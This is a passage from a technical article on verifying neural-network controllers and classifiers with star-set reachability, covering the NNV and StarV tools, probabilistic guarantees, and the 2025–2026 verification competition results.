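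10 + 1.4 × its own speed in m/s.

The lead car starts 90 to 92 metres along the road. The following car starts at 30 to 31 metres, travelling at 30 to 30.5 m/s. The initial gap is therefore at least 59 metres and the required distance is at most 52.7 metres, leaving a margin of at least 6.3 metres. Tran and colleagues split the lead car's starting speeds, from 24 to 30 m/s, into six 1 m/s ranges and analysed each separately with the over-approximate star method.

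The first experiments used a linear plant without friction. NNV proved the system safe for the three ranges from 27 to 30 m/s and found violations in the three from 24 to 27 m/s. The violations make physical sense because, when the lead car starts at 24 m/s, the gap initially closes by at least six metres a second, so the margin can vanish in about a second unless the following car slows down. A violation means that the car is following too closely, not that it has crashed. When NNV finds a violation in a range, at least one starting state in that range fails, but others may be safe.

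Tran and colleagues then added friction. If γ is a car's acceleration, a the commanded acceleration and v the speed, the equation for each car became

rate of change of γ = −2γ + 2a − 0.0001v².

All six ranges were now unsafe, including the three that NNV had just proved safe. Loose approximation can't explain this, because NNV returns "unsafe" only after it has simulated a run that breaks the rule. The authors called the result surprising and attributed it to the controller performing worse on a plant that differed from the frictionless model they had trained it on.

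At 30 m/s, the friction term changes a car's eventual acceleration by only 0.045 m/s², less than 1% of the lead driver's braking command. If the commands stayed the same, friction would set the lead car back by less than half a metre over the five seconds, and it would also slow the following car, which helps keep them apart. So for friction to cause these failures, either the frictionless system was safe by a very small margin, or the network issued noticeably different commands in response to slightly different measurements. The published results do not show which of these happened. The friction model also runs in continuous time, but this should matter little, since the linear model exactly matches the frictionless version of that model at each control step.

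In either case, the proof for the linear plant was correct, but its conclusion failed on a slightly different plant. NNV had proved only that the following car keeps its distance if the cars obey the linear plant's equations. The proof doesn't show how wrong those equations can be before the conclusion fails. Tran and colleagues drew a similar lesson about training, since a simulated plant never exactly matches a real one.

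An analyst can guard against this by modeling the mismatch as an unknown disturbance that acts on the car at every step and stays within a stated bound, instead of assuming no friction. With star sets, this adds new predicate variables at each step. The reachable set becomes larger and some proofs will fail, but a proof that succeeds covers every plant whose mismatch stays within the bound. Someone still has to measure a real car to set the bound.

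### Emergency braking

The 2019 braking study also depends on a model, but Tran and colleagues took more care in building it. They fitted a linear model of the car to data from CARLA, a driving simulator, and tested it systematically. They then trained the braking network by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. Before computing any reachable sets, they connected the network to the fitted model and compared the combined system's behaviour with CARLA's. These comparisons reduce the risk of a gross mismatch between the model and the simulator, but they don't test the model against a real car.

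The star-set method proved that the time to collision stayed above the required threshold, whereas the older polyhedron method could not. Tran and colleagues also reported finding the entire region of starting conditions for which safety is guaranteed. The true safe region could be larger, because their search stops where the proof fails, and the proof can fail even for a car that would have stopped in time.

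## How later work took up the open problems

In August 2020, the month Tran completed the dissertation, Tran, Xiang and Johnson published a survey that ended with what the field still could not do. Tran and Xiang listed five needs:

- methods that scale to larger networks and input sets without becoming too imprecise
- formal specifications for learned components, and ways to combine guarantees about components into one about the whole system
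- checks that run while the machine is operating
- training methods that include verification
- shared benchmarks and file formats

They also wrote that verification techniques could not yet handle a control loop containing a perception network, such as one that reads camera images. For those loops, they pointed to falsification, which searches for failures and scales better than verification.

### Larger networks and new kinds of network

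Tran and Xiang expected progress from combining exact and over-approximate analysis, and NNV now combines them. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) reproduce the NNV team's description of the tool in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. NNV first simulates a fixed number of inputs to look for a violation. If it finds none, it tries relaxed reachability, then a tighter over-approximation, and finally exact analysis where possible, stopping when it has a proof or runs out of time.

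Tran, now at the University of Florida, has meanwhile built a separate Python tool, *StarV*, with Choi and other colleagues. It is partly meant to reduce the memory use that limited ImageStars. If an attack changes only a few pixels, almost all entries in the basis images are initially zero, so StarV stores only the non-zero ones. On one problem for the image classifier VGG16, with 20 attacked pixels, this cut memory use from as much as 590 MB to 39 MB.

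Tran and colleagues then let 200 to 3,000 pixels vary. NNV ran out of memory on all four problems, while StarV proved the smallest in 11 minutes and the largest in just over two hours. Another star-set tool, nnenum, was almost as fast as StarV on the two smaller problems. α,β-CROWN, which has led recent competitions, reached the 12-hour limit on all four. However, Tran and colleagues ran the rival tools themselves, and they gave α,β-CROWN a "relufied" version of the network, apparently with the max-pooling layers rewritten as ReLU layers.

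Each pixel value could change by only a thousandth of one brightness level out of 255, which is too little for an ordinary image file to record. The input sets had far more dimensions than the line segments in the 2020 experiments on VGG16, but they were still extremely thin.

StarV also handles two common types of recurrent network, LSTMs and GRUs, which carry a memory from one input to the next. These networks multiply pairs of quantities that both depend on the input. A star set can't represent such a product exactly, so StarV encloses it in linear bounds. In tests on handwritten digits with changes to two time steps, StarV's most precise setting proved as many cases as the library behind α,β-CROWN when the changes were small, and more when they were larger.

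Later work also extended NNV to other kinds of network. A Vanderbilt dissertation, *Learning and Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Components*, developed a method for neural ODEs, networks whose internal state follows a differential equation. NNV3, the latest version, covers video, graph networks, fairness and changes to a network's weights. *ImageStar & VolumeStar*, part of the VeriVITAL laboratory's documentation, describes a VolumeStar as a star set whose centre and basis vectors are videos or three-dimensional medical scans. Its constraints keep the same form, Ca ≤ d.

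Weight changes are harder to represent in the framework. If the input is fixed, a layer's output before activation is linear in the weights, so the analyst can use the weight changes as predicate variables. But if the input also varies, the output contains products of input and weight variables, which the analyst has to approximate.

### Guarantees that come with a probability

An ordinary star set specifies which values the predicate variables may take but not which are likely. Tran (2025), in *ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Temporal Properties of Learning-enabled Systems*, gives them a multivariate normal distribution as well and calls the result a ProbStar. Its probability is

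Pr(Ca ≤ d),

the chance that randomly drawn variables satisfy the constraints.

Layers move and cut a ProbStar just as they do a star set. The analyst then adds up the probabilities of the unsafe parts. In the one-input network described earlier, the output exceeds 5 when x is between 0.445 and 0.455. If x is normally distributed with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, the probability of a violation is about 3.5%. The method requires piecewise linear activation functions and, in a control system, a linear plant.

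Tran and colleagues applied it to ACAS Xu networks that fail their safety properties. For one network that fails property 2, exact analysis took 21 minutes and produced 376,352 output sets, 80,621 of them unsafe. The probability of a violation was about nine in a million. When StarV discarded sets with a probability below one in 100,000, the analysis took under four minutes but narrowed the probability only to between four in a million and 5.4%.

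The exact figure of nine in a million leaves out the 1.3% of the distribution that lies outside the analysed inputs, so the true probability could be as high as about 1.3% if all of those inputs caused violations. The figure also conflicts with a random sampling check, which found four violations in ten million samples instead of the expected 90 or so. Chance can't explain so large a gap, so either one figure is wrong or the two calculations used different input distributions.

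The results for properties 3 and 4 are easier to interpret. In the two examples Tran and colleagues give, every output set is unsafe, so the network breaks the property on every input analysed. The original properties exclude these networks, among others.

Requirements for a machine often involve time, such as "if the gap becomes too short, the car must restore it within two seconds". Tran's ProbStar Temporal Logic expresses such requirements using "always" and "eventually" over a fixed number of steps, and the tool StarV computes the probability that the system satisfies them. On a learned cruise controller, StarV took 29 seconds to analyse 50 steps, while an earlier tool, NeuroSymbolic, took 357 seconds.

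StarV calculated a 0.9512 probability of meeting the requirement. The remaining 5% probably represents starting states outside the analysed set rather than a risk of failure. NeuroSymbolic found that every analysed starting state met the requirement with a margin, and 0.9512 is the probability that four independent normal variables all stay within 2.5 standard deviations of their means.

NNV offers a different kind of probabilistic guarantee, based on conformal prediction. The analyst draws n random inputs, runs the network on each, and gives each output a score, such as its distance from a reference output. For one more input from the same distribution, the score will be no higher than the k-th smallest of the n scores with probability at least

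k/(n + 1).

With 999 samples, the probability that the next score is no higher than the highest sampled score is at least 99.9%. The analyst only has to run the network, so the method works on networks far too large to analyze with star sets.

Such a guarantee can hold even when the network has a dangerous flaw. As with NNV's random search, 999 samples will probably all miss a spike that covers a hundred-thousandth of the input range. The analyst can then correctly state that the next random input will produce an output of zero with probability at least 99.9%, even though the output reaches 10 inside the spike. A reachable set would include the spike. The difference matters most when an attacker chooses the input, because the attacker doesn't choose at random.

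### Shared benchmarks and the competition for networks

Tran and Xiang declined to say which methods scaled best, because the field lacked common models and specifications. VNN-COMP, a competition that began in 2020, now provides both. For each problem, a tool receives a network, a property and a time limit. It earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing for answering "unknown", and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100.

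Ladner and colleagues report the results of the 2026 main track, which had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 problems. The table shows the top six tools and two others related to NNV.

| Place | Tool | Score | Violations found | Properties proved | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,182 | 1,982 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,161 | 1,947 | 0 |
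| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,093 | 1,586 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 998 | 1,639 | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 963 | 1,028 | 0 |
| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 898 | 878 | 1 |
| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 1,045 | 632 | 0 |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 695 | 683 | 58 |

NNV came fifth of 13, and the organisers counted it as taking part in 19 of the benchmarks. It found 81% as many violations as the winner but proved only 52% as many properties. NNV came fourth of six in a smaller track, with 271.3 points to the winner's 600. The Vanderbilt team also entered n2v, a successor to NNV that they wrote in Python so that users don't need a Matlab licence.

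The lack of wrong answers counts in NNV's favour, but it is limited evidence because the organisers treat a claimed proof as wrong only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. NNV's total may also include some probabilistic verdicts, since its entry used both conformal prediction and star sets and the published totals don't separate them.

The leading tools in both 2025 and 2026 combined linear bound propagation with branch and bound on graphics processors. Linear bound propagation encloses each neuron's output between two linear functions, which takes little more than matrix multiplication. If the resulting bound is too loose to settle the property, branch and bound splits the problem into two cases and tries again on each.

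The two-neuron network from earlier shows why this can take less work than computing the whole reachable set. The requirement was z ≤ 3, and the triangles gave an upper bound of 3.5. Splitting on the sign of y₂ lowers the bound to 2.5 in the negative case, which meets the requirement, and to 3.25 in the positive case, which does not. Splitting the positive case on the sign of y₁ gives bounds of 2.5 and 1.5, which completes the proof with three cases. Exact star analysis produces four sets, and it would still produce four if the limit were 3.4, when two cases would be enough. The saving can be much larger in a network with thousands of neurons.

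NNV also lags partly because its star-set methods run only on ordinary processors. Star sets may still be useful in a leading tool, since Vibecheck combines them with bound propagation, several other methods and a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, who co-wrote the ImageStar paper, built Vibecheck in two months, using the AI coding tool Claude Code to write the program.

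The competition has also made it possible to state more kinds of property. Its original file format could not express properties that compare two runs of the same network, such as the requirement that moving another aircraft farther away never makes the advice more urgent. VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, can express these, as well as properties that involve several networks. This partly meets Tran and Xiang's call for specification languages, but someone still has to work out what a perception network must get right for the whole car to be safe.

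### Control loops and training for verification

A second competition, ARCH-COMP, has a category for neural network control systems. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025) describes the results of five tools on 12 benchmarks, some with several variants. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues ran every tool on the same hardware but did not intend to rank the tools. The table gives the time in seconds that four of the tools took to prove selected properties.

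| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | NNV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 3.1 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 26.8 |
| Single pendulum | 3.8 | 0.6 | 11.1 | 99.5 |
| Cart with a rotating weight, ReLU controller | 9.7 | 2.8 | 232.1 | 25.0 |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 423.5 | 129.4 | no proof | no proof |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 2.0 | 20.9 | 5.2 | 405.3 |
| Quadrotor | 30.4 | 3,484.9 | no proof | no proof |

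The fifth tool, immrax, assumed that the controller reacts continuously instead of at fixed intervals, so its times are not comparable.

NNV reached a verdict on 15 of the 23 benchmark variants, eight of them from a single aircraft benchmark. CORA and CROWN-Reach each reached verdicts on 21, although one of CORA's held only for a smaller set of starting states. The NNV team attributed NNV's undecided cases to loose over-approximation. On the pendulum benchmark, NNV had to divide the starting states into 1,400 regions to keep its sets tight enough, while JuliaReach needed 12. No tool proved the spacecraft-docking benchmark safe.

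NNV's cruise-control proof includes air drag, which was also present in the 2020 study's failures. The proof doesn't contradict those failures, because it covers a much milder scenario. The lead driver brakes at 2 m/s² instead of 5, and the cars start at least 79 metres apart instead of 59.

The two navigation controllers bear on the request for training methods that include verification. One came from standard reinforcement learning, and the other from training on whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA proved the second controller safe about 200 times faster than the first, and NNV and JuliaReach could prove only the second one safe.

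Such training still falls well short for image classifiers. For VNN-COMP 2026, Konstantin Kaulen trained networks to be provably robust. On small colour photographs, one network was 83.5% accurate, and α,β-CROWN proved it correct and robust on 66.0% of the images when each pixel value could change by up to 2 out of 255. For a network trained for changes of up to 8 out of 255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Even with 1,000 seconds for each image, α,β-CROWN left about 5% of all cases undecided.

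In 2026, ARCH-COMP again had 12 benchmarks, with four tools, including CORA and CROWN-Reach, according to the abstracts in EasyChair's *ARCH26* (2026). Neither competition tests a deployed machine, so a high score is evidence of a good verifier but not of a safe car. VNN-COMP mostly examines networks without a plant. In the ARCH-COMP benchmarks, equations model the machine, and the controller receives the plant's state directly rather than through a camera or other sensor.

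### Checks during operation and cameras in the loop

A machine that checks its own safety while running can start its analysis from its current state, which leaves much less to cover than starting from every state it might meet. If the check fails, a simpler backup controller can take over, an arrangement called Simplex that Tran and Xiang mention. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (2022) applies conformal prediction to such runtime checks. Tran's group has used lidar and camera data to build linear models of how people and vehicles are moving, and has analysed those models during operation. When Tran and colleagues described their tool StarV, they had not yet fully integrated this work into it.

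Such a check uses the perception system's measurements but doesn't prove that they are correct. To verify the full loop in advance, an analyst needs the set of all images the camera could take from a given set of states, in any weather and against any background, which equations of motion don't provide. Tran and Xiang thought it unreasonable to expect a formal model of the surroundings and suggested that image-generating networks or realistic simulators might be the best available substitute.

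A VNN-COMP benchmark called cGAN uses the idea. One network generates a picture of the road with a vehicle at a given distance, and a second network processes the picture. The verifier treats the two as a single network whose input is five numbers instead of thousands of pixels. But a proof covers only pictures the generator can produce, so it doesn't apply in fog if the generator never produces foggy pictures.

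Another approach leaves the perception network out of the loop and treats the error in its distance estimate as a bounded disturbance, as the cruise-control study did with model mismatch. Someone still has to justify the bound for every image the camera might take.

Later work has made some progress on verifying control loops that include cameras. Tran and colleagues cite a 2022 framework for vision-based aircraft landing and a 2024 method that represents sets of camera images as intervals, but they describe the task as very challenging and slow because the input space is so large. *ScenicProver* (2025) works towards probabilistic guarantees for whole systems by combining results about their components.

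In MetaRoom, another VNN-COMP benchmark, the verifier has to prove that a network still recognises an object in a room after the camera moves, typically by a hundredth of a millimetre. By comparison, a car at 30 m/s travels three metres in a tenth of a second, the length of one control step in the cruise-control study.
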